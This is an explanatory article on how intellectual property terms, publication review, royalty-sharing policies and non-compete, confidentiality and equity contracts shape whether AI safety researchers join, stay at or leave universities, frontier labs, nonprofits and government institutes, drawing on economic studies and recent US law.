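# How intellectual property terms and publication rules affect where AI safety researchers work

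## The rules, the employers and the decision to stay or leave

AI safety research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as their developers intend, and of how much harm they could do. Universities, companies, nonprofits and government bodies employ people to do this work. Each employer sets terms on who owns an invention, who collects the income from it, what may appear in a public paper, and what a researcher may say after leaving. These terms vary a great deal, so researchers also choose which rules they will work under when they choose a job.

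### The employers

Universities employ professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students whose careers depend on published papers. Universities seldom stop a paper from coming out, but they usually claim the patents on what their staff invent. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, generally pay far more and can let safety researchers study the internals of unreleased models. They also have competitors who would want to know what those researchers learn.

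Nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI models can do and how dangerous that could be, rely largely on grants and donations. Most have no product to protect, so they have little reason to hide their own methods, although a nonprofit that tests a company's model may have to keep that company's secrets. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test models and advise officials. Their staff work under civil service rules, and also under national security rules when the subject is weapons or cyberattacks.

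These categories overlap. Anthropic is a company with investors, but its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against both the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. That duty is broad enough to justify either publishing or withholding a given safety paper.

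### Patents, copyright, trade secrets and contracts

A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In exchange, the inventor makes the technical information public, according to the National Science Board's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (2026). The University of Miami's *Protect Intellectual Property*, a guide for the university's inventors, gives the term as up to 20 years.

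Copyright protects original works of authorship once they are fixed in a tangible medium, according to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). It covers the wording of a paper or the text of a program, but not the ideas in them. Under the USPTO's *Trade secret policy*, information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because it is not generally known, others cannot obtain it by proper means, and the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Protection has no time limit, but it ends when any of these conditions fails.

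Two further terms, invention assignment and publication review, come from the employer. An invention assignment is a contract clause that gives the employer ownership of what an employee invents. US employers rely on it because an invention there generally belongs at first to the person who made it. The clause does not by itself stop a paper from being published. Publication review is the employer's process for approving, changing, delaying or refusing a paper before it becomes public. A review may also end in an embargo, a fixed delay before the authors may release an approved paper.

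Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, with a US chapter by the law firm Sidley Austin, examines an AI system part by part because no single intellectual property right covers the whole system. The table applies that analysis to the things AI researchers make.

| Product | Main protection in the United States | What happens on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Copyright in the wording | Readers may use the ideas unless a patent covers them |
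| Code | Copyright; sometimes a patent on what the code does | The owner keeps the copyright, but others may imitate the function |
| Model weights | Trade secret and contract | The secret ends |
| Training methods | Trade secret; a patent for some specific technical improvements | The secret ends; a patent filed in time survives |
| Datasets and test questions | Trade secret and contract; thin copyright in an original selection | The secret ends |

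Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds to an input. They are the most valuable thing a frontier lab owns and the hardest to fit into the older categories of intellectual property. According to Chambers, weights lack the human author that copyright requires because a training process generates them, and patents don't cover bare numbers. As of mid-2026, no US court had squarely recognised copyright in weights. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, also treats weights as neither expressive works nor discrete inventions.

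Training methods have a better chance of a patent. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, a federal appeals court ruled that applying generic machine learning to a new field does not qualify; the applicant has to improve the machine learning itself. The patent office has since become more welcoming, and a new technique for making models honest might well pass. But the applicant must describe how the technique works. The office's appeal board rejected one set of claims, in *Ex parte Allen*, because the application disclosed no algorithm. It upheld another, in *Ex parte Kirti*, where the application gave the details that a lab would most like to keep from a rival: the type of model, its inputs and outputs, and how the inventors had trained it.

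Safety work is not exempt from these rules. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of technical ways to protect image-generating models, lists alignment procedures (the training steps that make a model follow its developers' intentions) among a model owner's assets, along with weights and architectures. The list has no legal force, but it fits the situation of a safety researcher at a company, whose best method may also give the company a commercial advantage.

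### Why secrecy often matters more than patents

Trade secrecy requires no application or disclosure and can last indefinitely. It also covers things that a patent cannot, including what lawyers call negative know-how, or knowledge of what failed. This is a large category in safety research, where a finding that a safeguard does not work can be as useful to others as a finding that one does. However, a trade secret gives no protection against a rival who reaches the same result independently or by taking a product apart. A patent does protect against independent invention, but *Secrecy and Patents*, an economic study of US trade secret law, points out that the patent's text helps competitors invent around it.

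Companies' own ratings are consistent with this reasoning. *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, reports a 2022 survey of US companies that perform or fund research and development. Trade secrets were rated very important by 45.5% of the companies, and utility patents, which cover how something works, by 28.1%. The gap was wider among software publishers (45.0% against 16.2%) and narrower among companies with 25,000 or more employees (66.7% against 58.3%), so the very large companies that own some AI labs have reason to care about both. The survey covers companies in general and gives no separate figure for AI labs. Its results are also getting old, and the center left the intellectual property questions out of its 2023 survey.

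Patenting a method delays a paper only until the lab files the application, and the researchers can publish the next day. A lab that relies on secrecy cannot publish the method without losing protection. It also has to show that it made reasonable efforts to keep the method secret, and Chambers lists staff training, offboarding procedures and contractual protections among the usual ones. Publication review fits that list. A preference for trade secrets over patents therefore pushes a company towards stricter control of papers, whatever its managers think of open science.

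Companies also use contracts to protect intellectual property. Of some 4.9 million US companies of all kinds in 2021, 13.9% used nondisclosure agreements or non-competes, while 1.6% had utility patents, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Companies with intellectual property protection methods, by industry*. A non-compete bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time.

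Secrecy can have safety motives as well as commercial ones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving people access to model weights only if they need it, and only for as long as they do, both to prevent misuse and to protect intellectual property. When a restriction serves both purposes, an outsider can rarely tell from the restriction alone which mattered more.

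### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a researcher in job 1 has an offer of job 2. The researcher stays if

w₁ + r₁ + v·p₁ + m₁ ≥ w₂ + r₂ + v·p₂ + m₂ − c

Here w is yearly pay, and r is the yearly income the researcher expects from inventions. The term p is the share of the work, from 0 to 1, that the employer allows the researcher to publish, and v is the money value this researcher puts on publishing everything rather than nothing. The term m is the money value of being able to affect AI safety in the job, and c is the cost of leaving, whether from forfeited shares, a house move, or months out of work that a contract imposes.

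In this example with invented numbers, r is zero and m is the same in both jobs, so both drop out. The present job pays $300,000, and the researcher can publish 30% of the work (p = 0.3). The other job pays $260,000 and the researcher can publish 90% (p = 0.9), but leaving costs $15,000. For a researcher with v = $100,000, the present job is worth 300,000 + 30,000 = $330,000 and the other is worth 260,000 + 90,000 − 15,000 = $335,000, so the researcher leaves. For a colleague with v = $50,000, the present job is worth $315,000 and the other $290,000, so the colleague stays.

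The dividing line is where the two sides are equal, at v = 55,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $91,700. If the present employer tightens its review so that only 10% of the work is published, the line drops to 55,000 ÷ 0.8, or $68,750, and everyone whose v lies between the two figures now prefers to leave. A strict rule therefore changes who stays as well as how many. It drives out the people who care most about publishing, and if the lab replaces them with newcomers who accepted the rule in advance, the change won't be visible in its headcount. Whether the research suffers depends on whether people who care more about publishing also tend to be more skilled or more willing to report bad news, which this calculation can't determine.

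The employer could instead pay people to put up with the rule. Cutting p from 0.3 to 0.1 costs the researcher with v = $100,000 the equivalent of $20,000 a year, and a raise of that size would cancel the loss. Economists call such extra pay a compensating differential and have used job offers to estimate its size for scientists in general. The employer could also make leaving harder. If c rises from $15,000 to $40,000 in the original example, the other job is worth only $310,000 to the same researcher, who now stays but is no happier. Low turnover is therefore poor evidence that staff do not mind a publication rule.

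The example holds m equal, which hides its effect, but in practice m may outweigh everything else. Some safety researchers think they can do the most good inside a frontier lab, close to the models that worry them, while others think working there speeds up the danger. According to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on Anthropic's share offering, the company's founders present its mission as a competitive advantage that helps attract talented staff, and the prospectus lists drifting away from that mission as a risk.

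Treating m and p as separate is also a simplification. A safety method that stays inside one company protects only that company's models, so a researcher who wants every lab to use it loses some m whenever p falls. A publication limit therefore matters more to that researcher than the effect of missing papers on their career would suggest. A researcher who believes a particular result would help attackers may instead welcome the review.

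### Reasons, correlations and causes

People leave AI employers for many reasons unrelated to publishing, and some departures have no public explanation. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* describes top researchers weighing financial rewards, access to computing power, a company's chances of leading the field, and whether its leaders will use that power responsibly. Strategy and ethics alone can be enough reason to leave. Anthropic began in 2021 with researchers who left OpenAI out of concern about safe development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

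A researcher who leaves after a rule change may not have left because of it, and their own account does not always settle the question. Suppose the lab employing the researcher with v = $100,000 used to allow half of the work to be published. The job was worth $350,000 to the researcher, who stayed. The lab then cuts the share to 30%, which lowers the value to $330,000, and the researcher takes the rival's offer at $335,000. The rule change caused the departure in the sense that the researcher would otherwise have stayed. But a $6,000 raise would also have prevented it, so the researcher could truthfully give either publishing or money as the reason.

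It helps to distinguish three kinds of claim: stated reasons, correlations and causal effects. A stated reason is what a person gives in an interview or a farewell post. It is often the only evidence of motive, but people may prefer not to mention money, and some have signed a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticise the employer. A correlation is a pattern, such as more departures at labs with strict review. The causal effect of a rule change is the difference between the number of people who left under the new rule and the number who would have left under the old one, and nobody can observe the second number.

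Researchers have to estimate a rule's effect on departures, often with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. In an invented example, yearly departures rise from 8 to 12 per hundred researchers at a lab that tightens publication review, and from 7 to 10 at a similar lab with no new rule. The first lab's increase is 4 and the second's is 3, so the estimated effect is 1 extra departure per hundred researchers. This estimate is reliable only to the extent that departures at the two labs would have risen by the same amount without the new rule.

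That assumption is doubtful for frontier labs. Axios notes that the expected share offerings at Anthropic and OpenAI gave those two companies a financial pull that publicly traded rivals could not match, and that one major departure can set off others. Departures may also affect the rules. Anthropic's prospectus lists the possible loss of key staff as a business risk, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, and a company that loses people to competitors might tighten its secrecy rules in response. There are too few frontier labs for statistics to do much to separate these effects. Economists can learn far more from a change in national law that alters the terms at every university in a country on the same day.

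## University patent ownership and royalty shares

Until 2003, Norwegian academics owned their inventions outright, under a rule called professor's privilege. A law that took effect on 1 January that year gave ownership to the universities and left researchers with about a third of the income. Norway was aiming for the American system, in which universities already offered researchers roughly the same share. The inventor's share also varies enough among American universities for economists to test whether its size matters. Nearly all of this evidence covers academic scientists in general, and none of it is specific to AI safety researchers.

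### From invention to royalty cheque

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 transferred the rights to federally funded university inventions from the US government to the universities (Hvide and Jones, *University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege*, 2016). In return, universities must pay their inventors part of the income, according to JIPEL, an intellectual property journal at New York University. They must spend the rest on research and education (Ouellette and Tutt, *How Do Patent Incentives Affect University Researchers?*, 2020).

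A researcher who has made something patentable discloses it to the university's technology transfer office, which decides whether to claim the invention and pay for a patent. One application can cost thousands of dollars, and filing abroad costs substantially more, according to *Why Universities and Companies Give Up Ownership of Federally Funded Inventions*. But tight budgets account for only about 1% of the cases in which an institution declines ownership. About 14% fall into a catch-all category that the article discusses together with open source.

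If the office goes ahead, it looks for a company that will pay to use the patent. It takes its costs out of the payments and divides the rest, the net income, among the inventors, their department or laboratory, and the university.

Suppose a company pays $40,000 a year for a licence and the university deducts $10,000 in costs. The inventors' 33% share of the remaining $30,000 is $9,900. If there are two inventors, each will probably get half, or $4,950, since Kotha and Lovallo (2014) found that equal splits were the norm at a large US technology transfer organisation. But most inventions are never licensed. If this one had a one-in-five chance of being licensed when it was disclosed, the expected value of each inventor's share at that point was $990 a year.

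That $990 is r in the model of whether to stay or leave. Raising the royalty share from 33% to 50% would increase it to $1,500. The two jobs in that model differed by $40,000 in pay, so an extra $510 would change the decision only if the two options were otherwise almost equally attractive.

If anything, the invented licence earns more than a typical one. Lach and Schankerman (2004), in *Incentives and Invention in Universities*, studied 102 US universities between 1991 and 1999. At half of them, the average licence earned less than $17,000. The average university earned $3.4 million a year from licensing, but the median was $620,000 because a few universities earned over $40 million.

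A researcher can't count on being one of the rare exceptions, and the university keeps the patent if the researcher leaves. The University of Pennsylvania kept the patents on Katalin Karikó's messenger RNA research. According to Good Science Project, a science policy blog, the university has earned about $1.2 billion in royalties from them, although Karikó left academia over a decade ago.

University policy determines whether inventors keep receiving royalties after they leave. If they do, income from past inventions is the same in either job and does not affect the decision to move. If payments stop, the lost royalties are a cost of leaving, like forfeited stock.

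### How much the inventor gets

Of the 102 universities, 58 paid inventors a flat percentage, which averaged 41%. The other 44 used a schedule in which the percentage fell as an invention earned more. Those schedules began at 53% on average and ended at 30% for inventions that earned over $1 million.

Fermilab, a US government physics laboratory, has a simple schedule of this kind. It pays inventors 50% of the first $10,000 of annual net royalties and 25% of anything above that, according to *Programs Enabling Deep Technology Transfer from National Labs* (2022). Inventors would receive $10,000 (33%) on royalties of $30,000, and $252,500 (about 25%) on royalties of $1 million.

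The table gives other examples. The Cornell figures come from JIPEL, the other universities' figures from Ouellette and Tutt, and the government laboratories' figures from *Programs Enabling Deep Technology Transfer from National Labs*.

| Institution | Inventors' share |
|---|---|
| Caltech | 15% of net income, raised to 25% in 1994 |
| Cornell | One third of net income |
| University of Washington | 100% of initial income, changed to a flat 33% in 2004 |
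| University of Iowa | 25%, changed to 100% of initial income in 2005 |
| Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos | 35% of net royalties |
| Sandia | 20% |
| Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest | Roughly 15% |

Some policies let researchers decide part of the split. University Affairs' *Ownership structure of intellectual property at universities* describes a Canadian institution where the laboratory and the inventors together receive 45% of the income. The principal investigator, who runs the laboratory, divides this between them, and each side must get between 15% and 30% of the total income. A professor who cares more about hiring students than about personal income may value the laboratory's share as much as the inventors' share.

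### Royalty shares and licence income

Lach and Schankerman compared universities' royalty policies with annual survey data on their licensing. After adjusting for size, academic quality, research funding and technology transfer office resources, they found that universities that gave inventors a larger share of royalties earned more from licences. The relationship was much stronger at private universities than at public ones.

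At private universities, giving inventors a higher share of licence income even increased the amount the university kept. A university that earns $1 million net from licences and pays inventors 33% keeps $670,000. If it raises their share to 50%, its licence income must grow by more than a third, to over $1.34 million, for it to keep more than before.

The proposed explanation for the gap between private and public universities is that a share of the income is worth little if the technology transfer office is bad at finding licensees. In a survey of technology transfer directors, private universities were more likely to tie staff pay to results, were less constrained by state rules, and gave more weight to income relative to aims such as regional development.

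Higher royalty shares seemed to work mainly by making inventions more valuable. An earlier version of the paper, *Incentives and Invention in Universities* (Lach and Schankerman, 2003), also reported an increase in the number of inventions.

A generous royalty share for inventors could raise a university's income in two ways. It could make the scientists already there work harder on commercial projects, or it could attract productive inventors from elsewhere, which economists call sorting. Lach and Schankerman found some evidence of both. Sorting is the effect that influences where researchers work. If one university attracts two prolific inventors from another, its income rises and the other's falls, but the country has no more inventions than before. If all universities raised their royalty shares, the attraction would cancel out.

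Lach and Schankerman took the policies from university websites in the summer of 2001, but the income figures covered the 1990s. When they asked the universities about earlier changes, 53 replied, and 16 of those had changed their shares during the period. Most of the comparison was therefore between different universities, and even a large sample could not rule out that a university with an entrepreneurial culture might both pay inventors well and earn a lot from licences. In a companion article, *Royalty sharing and technology licensing in universities* (2004), Lach and Schankerman reported that the shares were largely unrelated to size, quality and most other characteristics they could observe. This is somewhat reassuring, but the characteristics they listed did not include culture.

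### The coding errors

Ouellette and Tutt re-examined the effect of royalty shares using the policies of 152 universities and more years of data. They concluded that coding errors had produced the earlier result on licence income. In their own analyses, they found no compelling evidence that a larger royalty share significantly affected any outcome, including invention disclosures, patent applications, issued patents and net licensing income, according to JIPEL.

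Turning a written royalty policy into a number for statistical analysis takes considerable judgement. For example, if a policy pays inventors all of the first $10,000 of net income and 25% of the rest, they receive $15,000 of a $30,000 total, or 50%. Coding that policy as either 100% or 25% would misstate their share. For such schedules, Lach and Schankerman weighted each bracket by how often universities' income per disclosure fell into it. They counted money for the laboratory as the inventor's only if the inventor controlled it.

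If a university changed its share mid-decade, as Caltech did, and nobody reported the change, the later share would also be wrongly paired with income from before the change. Errors of any of these kinds do the most damage when they affect one of the few universities with very large licence incomes, since those few can skew the whole regression.

Ouellette's curriculum vitae (2026) lists the correction in a special issue for a 2019 replication conference, with its data online, so other researchers can check it. Lach and Schankerman do not appear to have published a reply. For now the correction deserves more weight than the original finding, because it covers more universities and years and makes better use of changes over time. Comparing inventors at the same university before and after a policy change prevents lasting differences in culture between universities from distorting the result.

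Ouellette and Tutt also looked at lateral moves, in which a professor leaves one university for a similar post at another. They concentrated on the most active patenters, who have the most income at stake and so would be most likely to consider royalties when choosing where to work. They found no compelling evidence that royalties influenced these professors' moves.

The lateral-move test is good evidence against a strong effect of royalties but much weaker evidence against a slight one, because a small sample of moves can easily miss a real effect. Suppose half of all movers would end up at a university with a higher share if royalties made no difference, and royalties raise this to 60%. A standard statistical test at the 5% level would detect the effect only about one time in four with 50 moves, and about four times in five with 200. Prolific patenters are few, and they also move for salaries,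 laboratory space and family.

The finding of no effect is also limited in scope. Every university in the data already owned its researchers' inventions, and royalty shares ranged from 20% to 68%, according to JIPEL. Ouellette and Tutt point out that patents might still motivate researchers through reputation or the companies they make possible.

### What inventors say in Portugal and Spain

Surveys of inventors help explain why royalty shares have so little visible effect. In *Royalty sharing, effort and invention in universities*, Arqué-Castells, Cartaxo and colleagues (2016) asked academic inventors in Portugal and Spain about royalties. A third said the existing shares motivated them, though few in this group called royalties highly influential. Another third said larger shares, or better information about royalties, could motivate them, and the remaining third did not care.

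These are stated reasons, but in university-level data, higher royalty shares were not associated with more patents or more licence income. The researchers attribute this to the inventions' poor commercial prospects, which left little income to share. Some inventors could not produce anything a company would license, and some technology transfer offices may not have tried hard enough to sell what they had.

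Arqué-Castells and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that those using data on universities, including Lach and Schankerman's, reported that higher royalty shares raised income or patenting, while those using data on individual inventors found no such effect and pointed to reputation instead. An earlier Spanish study, covering 2001 to 2005, also found higher licence income where shares were higher, so university data conflict even within Spain.

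The findings may conflict partly because university-level and individual-level data capture different effects. A university's total can rise because it recruited a few successful inventors, even if no individual changed their behaviour. But coding errors could produce the same pattern, and after Ouellette and Tutt's correction, the studies of individuals seem more reliable.

### Norway's change of ownership

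In June 2002, Norway's parliament voted unanimously to abolish professor's privilege, the rule that let university researchers own their inventions. Germany, Austria, Denmark and Finland passed similar laws in the same period, partly because their governments admired the commercial success of American universities. They hoped that a university with a stake in an invention would pay for patents, search for licensees and make commercialization easier for researchers.

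The researcher's income from an invention, however, fell by two thirds before tax. With a marginal tax rate of about 50%, a Norwegian academic had kept 50 kroner of every 100 in profit, but kept only about 17 under the new rules. The university also gained control over the invention, though the rights went back to the inventor if the university did not claim them within six months of disclosure.

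Hvide and Jones used difference-in-differences to measure what followed. In its basic form their equation is

y = a + b·Post + c·Treat + d·(Treat × Post)

where y is the number of start-ups or patents, Post is 1 from 2003 onwards and 0 before, and Treat is 1 for university researchers and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient d is the estimated effect of the reform.

National registers identify the founders of every incorporated company in Norway from 2000 to 2007. The share of university researchers who started a company in a given year fell from 0.678% before the reform to 0.224% after it, while the rate in the wider workforce rose by 2.1%. Had university researchers followed the wider trend, their rate would have been about 0.69%, so the actual rate was 68% lower than the trend implied. The regression estimated a 67% fall, or 49% when the comparison group was people with doctorates who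 worked outside universities.

The share of university researchers who patented each year fell from 1.61% before the reform to 0.75% after it. Patenting also fell in the rest of the workforce, but only by 14%, and the reform's estimated effect in the regression is a 48% drop in university patenting. The remaining inventions also seem to have been less valuable, since citations from other patents to each university patent were about 25% lower than they would have been without the reform. Among university start-ups founded before the reform, 12% obtained a patent within five years, compared with 2% of those founded after.

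Most of the researchers stayed at universities but started fewer companies and patented less. Hvide and Jones considered two ways the data could have exaggerated the fall. They traced family members and ownership chains and found no sign that researchers had hidden new companies behind relatives or existing firms. To test whether entrepreneurial researchers had left and started companies elsewhere, they followed everyone who had worked at a university from 2000 to 2002, including those who later left. Start-ups in this group fell by a similar amount, and patents followed the same pattern.

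The start-up result is based on only 128 companies founded by university researchers over the eight years, about 25 a year before the reform and 11 after it. The years before the reform also include the end of the dot-com boom, although the comparison groups should account for much of that. University patents peaked in 2002, and some researchers may have hurried to file between the vote in June and the change in January, which would exaggerate the later drop. Even so, the agreement between two separate sets of records makes a large effect hard to dismiss. Hvide and Jones later published the paper in the *American Economic Review* in 2018.

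The Norwegian study and Ouellette and Tutt's tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Norway cut the inventor's share from 100% to about 33% and also transferred control of the patents to universities, whereas American universities vary the share while keeping control. Perhaps only very large changes in income matter, or academics mind losing control more than losing money. It is unclear from the Norwegian reform which explanation is right, because income and control changed together, along with the introduction of new technology transfer offices.

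The other European reforms may not have had effects of the same size. Germany wrote the researcher's one-third share into law, while in Norway it began as an expectation that a committee chairman voiced in parliament. Hvide and Jones also cite earlier research in which firms owned the great majority of university-based inventions in France, Italy and Sweden, whereas US universities owned 69% of theirs. A law that gives ownership to the university would have a different effect where researchers routinely pass inventions to industry.

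The Bayh-Dole Act is a poor comparison because it took rights from the government rather than from researchers. US university patenting in 1999 was about five times its 1980 level, but it was already growing before the Act, and there is no evidence that the Act changed the trend.

The University of Toronto moved in the opposite direction from Norway, offering researchers ownership of most of their inventions in return for 25% of the proceeds. Eight years later, its researchers were disclosing about 120 inventions a year, according to Start Up's *University of Toronto and the UT Innovations Foundation*, which called the results of this policy and a reorganisation dramatic. Because the two changes came together and there was no comparison group, the case can only suggest that ownership helped.

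### Spin-outs, outside work and leave

Patents cover little of an AI system, so an academic who wants to make money from AI research may do better to start a company to develop their university work, called a spin-out, than to license a patent. If the university owns the invention, the founders need its permission to use it, and the university may ask for shares in the company, with or without royalties.

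The size of a university's stake in a spin-out can matter far more than an ordinary royalty share. If the university takes 10%, a professor holds 40%, and the company sells for $30 million, the professor receives $12 million. If the university had taken 25% and everyone else's holding had shrunk in proportion, the professor would have held a third and received $10 million.

The founder may also get back some of the university's part. Under the University of Toronto's inventions policy, revenue from an invention includes money from selling shares. If the university in the example treated its $3 million that way and paid inventors 33%, the inventors would divide another $990,000.

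Researchers who avoid patents may still face these negotiations. *Striking the Balance* (2025) notes that technology transfer offices also consider copyright, trademarks and trade secrets. A university may therefore have a claim on the code behind a software company.

Canadian universities with large AI groups differ in some of their terms. The University of Waterloo, for example, lets inventors own their work. In parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, a speaker for the university called this a "huge drawing power" for students and faculty. The speaker was defending the policy and offered no figures.

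The University of British Columbia's *Inventions Policy* (2019) lets inventors disclose their work publicly and gives them a licence to use their own inventions non-commercially. It excludes scholarly writing from the research products it covers.

Outside-work rules set how much time an academic may spend on consulting or on a company, and who owns the results. The usual allowance in the United States is about one day a week. Ownership is harder to settle because the client normally wants any invention the consultant makes, and the university may claim it too. In *US Faculty Patenting Inside and Outside the University*, Thursby, Fuller and Thursby examined 5,811 patents naming US faculty members as inventors. Companies were the sole owners of 26% of them, although university employment policies would normally have given those patents to the university. Some of these patents came from legitimate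 consulting. A low royalty share gives a professor an extra reason to do inventive work while consulting.

Leave rules let a professor work full-time for a company for a fixed period and then return. They make leaving less risky, because a researcher who dislikes the company still has a job to go back to. This probably encourages more people to try industry, but may also bring back some who would otherwise have resigned for good. A researcher on leave is still likely to sign the company's invention assignment, and needs to know before starting which employer will own the work.

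Junior researchers have less of this protection. Lerner and colleagues observe in *The Wandering Scholars* (2025) that senior academics sometimes place a student or postdoctoral researcher with a start-up. The company then gets the professor's idea, and the junior colleague changes employer while the professor keeps the university post.

### Inventing and staying

A researcher can respond to worse terms without changing jobs, by inventing less, disclosing less or starting fewer companies. Most of the research on royalty shares and ownership measures these responses. In Norway, Hvide and Jones tested whether departures from universities explained the fall in inventions, but they did not estimate the reform's effect on departures.

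Background figures make a mass exodus from Norwegian universities unlikely. The number of people with doctorates working at these universities grew by 65% between 2000 and 2007, while the number working elsewhere grew by 39%. The universities could still have lost some inventors despite this growth.

There is evidence from companies that taking ownership away from inventors can reduce departures. After a US court ruling moved invention rights from inventors to their employers, the affected inventors became less likely to leave, according to Armstrong, Glaeser and colleagues (2024). The ruling may have had this effect mainly by stopping people from taking an invention with them. That would have made their work worth less to the next employer and leaving less attractive, whether or not they liked the new terms.

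A professor who is allowed to found a company on generous terms has a reason to stay at a university, but one who owns an invention outright can also resign and build the company elsewhere. Waterloo's testimony concerns a different decision, the choice of where to apply. Among the American and Norwegian studies, only the lateral-move test directly measures where established inventors go, and it found no clear response to royalty shares.

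### Patents in safety research

Most work on AI safety produces papers, tests, code and arguments about risk, and little of it leads to a patent that a company would pay to use. An academic in the field can therefore expect close to zero royalty income under any schedule. To make up the $40,000 pay gap in the earlier model, a researcher would need more than eight licences like the one that paid each inventor $4,950 a year, and few academics in any subject have that many.

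The exceptions would be techniques with commercial uses, such as a way to make a model more reliable or a tool that monitors its behavior. A professor with one of these might start a company, and the Norwegian findings on start-ups would then be more relevant than the American ones on royalties. But the Norwegian findings are least informative about computing, because information technology start-ups declined across Norway after the boom. Hvide and Jones compared university researchers with other people with doctorates and found no statistically significant fall in higher-technology start-ups at universities. The fall became large and clear only after they excluded information technology. Their percentages imply roughly ten university start-ups in that sector in the three years before the reform and nine in the five years after, too few to support a conclusion about AI.

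Safety researchers have reason to care who controls an invention, because a university can earn more by licensing a patent exclusively, while the inventor of a safety method may want every AI developer to use it for free. Hvide and Jones mention conflict between a researcher who wants wide use and a university that prefers monopoly pricing as one way that transferring ownership to the university could discourage invention.

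The usual defence of exclusive licences is that a company won't spend money developing an invention if rivals can copy it. That may hold for a drug, but a laboratory can often adopt a published training method without one. *University Patenting* (Ouellette and Weires, 2019) argues that where companies would use an invention anyway, the evidence does not yet justify the costs of a university patent. An academic who wants a safety method to spread therefore has reason to ask, before accepting a post, whether the university lets inventors release their work freely. A right like the one at British Columbia could matter more to them than any royalty share.

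## Company contracts on secrecy, competing jobs and speaking out

Some of the contracts that a researcher signs at a frontier lab still apply after the researcher leaves. They can limit what the researcher takes to the next job, when that job may start, and what the researcher may say about the old one. The researcher may therefore find it harder to leave than a professor, who can resign over a university's patent policy and start at another university the next term. In the model of whether to stay or leave, most of these contract terms raise c, the cost of leaving.

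### What a lab researcher signs

In California, an employment contract cannot give the employer rights to what employees invent entirely in their own time and without its equipment or trade secrets, unless the invention relates to its business. Almost any idea about AI safety relates to an AI company's business, so a researcher who leaves one has to abandon unfinished ideas or ask the old employer for permission to use them.

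A confidentiality agreement lets people take their general skills to a new job but not the company's secrets, and it is hard to tell the two apart. A researcher who has spent a year learning that a safeguard fails could reveal a trade secret by warning new colleagues about it. Secrecy can also hurt researchers who apply for academic jobs, because university hiring committees can't read unpublished work and may give little weight to years of good research inside a lab.

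A non-compete costs much more if the researcher is unpaid while it lasts. In the earlier example, the present job was worth $330,000 a year to the researcher, and the new job was worth $350,000 before the cost of leaving. Six months without work or pay would cost this researcher $165,000, and the extra $20,000 a year from the new job would take more than eight years to make up for that.

Garden leave is a notice period in which the employer keeps paying but the departing employee may not work. Six months of it would cost the same researcher only $15,000, the value of publishing in the old job, which the new job would make up in nine months. But they would also spend half a year away from a field that changes every month. If being able to affect AI safety is worth $100,000 a year to them, the leave would cost another $50,000, and the new job would take more than three years to make up the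 total.

Unvested equity is stock that an employee will own only after staying for a set time. A researcher due to receive $600,000 of it over the next two years loses that sum by leaving now. A rival company can replace it with its own shares, but a nonprofit or a government institute has none to offer. Unvested equity therefore discourages moves into independent safety work more than moves to competitors.

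A non-disparagement clause removes much of the reason to leave for someone who wants to warn the public, since they would lose their influence inside the company without becoming free to criticize it. The clause makes no difference to someone who plans to leave quietly.

### Where non-competes are enforceable

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, issued a rule that would have banned most non-competes nationwide. A federal court in Texas blocked it that August, according to National Law Review's *Noncompete Agreements in 2026*. The court ruled that the rule was arbitrary and that the agency had no authority to issue it. The FTC voted 3 to 1 in September 2025 to drop its appeals and formally withdrew the rule on 12 February 2026 (Orrick, 2026). The agency can still challenge individual employers, but its main case so far has involved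 a pet cremation company. A bill in Congress to ban most non-competes has not advanced since senators reintroduced it in June 2025.

State law therefore governs noncompetes in the US. The table shows how much the rules differ for a well-paid AI researcher. The US entries come from National Law Review's *The Noncompete Map is Splintering* and Mayer Brown's *Recent Developments In US Noncompete Law* (2026). The UK entry comes from Mondaq's *Government Announces Plans To Limit Non-competes In New Legislation* and the Law Gazette.

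| Place | Non-competes for a highly paid employee, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| California | Void, with very limited exceptions |
| Washington State | Void from 30 June 2027, whenever the employee signed |
| Colorado | Allowed if no broader than necessary to protect trade secrets |
| Illinois | Allowed above $75,000 a year, with 14 days to review the clause |
| Florida | Allowed for up to four years |
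| United Kingdom | Allowed if the employer can show the restriction is reasonable; no statutory limit on length and no duty to pay |

California matters most, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. For contracts signed in or after January 2026, the state also restricts "stay-or-pay" terms, which make employees owe their employer money for leaving. A worker can recover at least $5,000 for a violation. Companies may still reclaim part of a signing bonus under certain conditions, such as reducing the amount owed over time. Washington's new law goes further in one respect by also barring employers from threatening to enforce a non-compete or telling workers that they are under one.

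Florida's 2025 law instead makes non-competes easier to enforce. It covers people whose base salary is more than twice the local average wage, which would include most AI researchers. If an employer that has followed the law's procedures asks a court to enforce a non-compete, the court must order the employee to comply while the case continues. To lift the order, the employee has to prove a defence by clear and convincing evidence. Florida's legislators argued that employers share more information and invest more in training when they can rely on such contracts. Safety teams might likewise get more access to models if labs were less afraid of losing staff to rivals, though the leading Californian labs give safety staff that access without non-competes.

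Companies can also try to use their equity plans like non-competes. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie*, Delaware's Supreme Court upheld a partnership agreement under which departing partners forfeited money if they joined a competitor. The court did not review whether the restriction was reasonable, a test courts normally apply to non-competes. The decision rested on Delaware partnership law, and how far it extends to ordinary employees' shares is uncertain.

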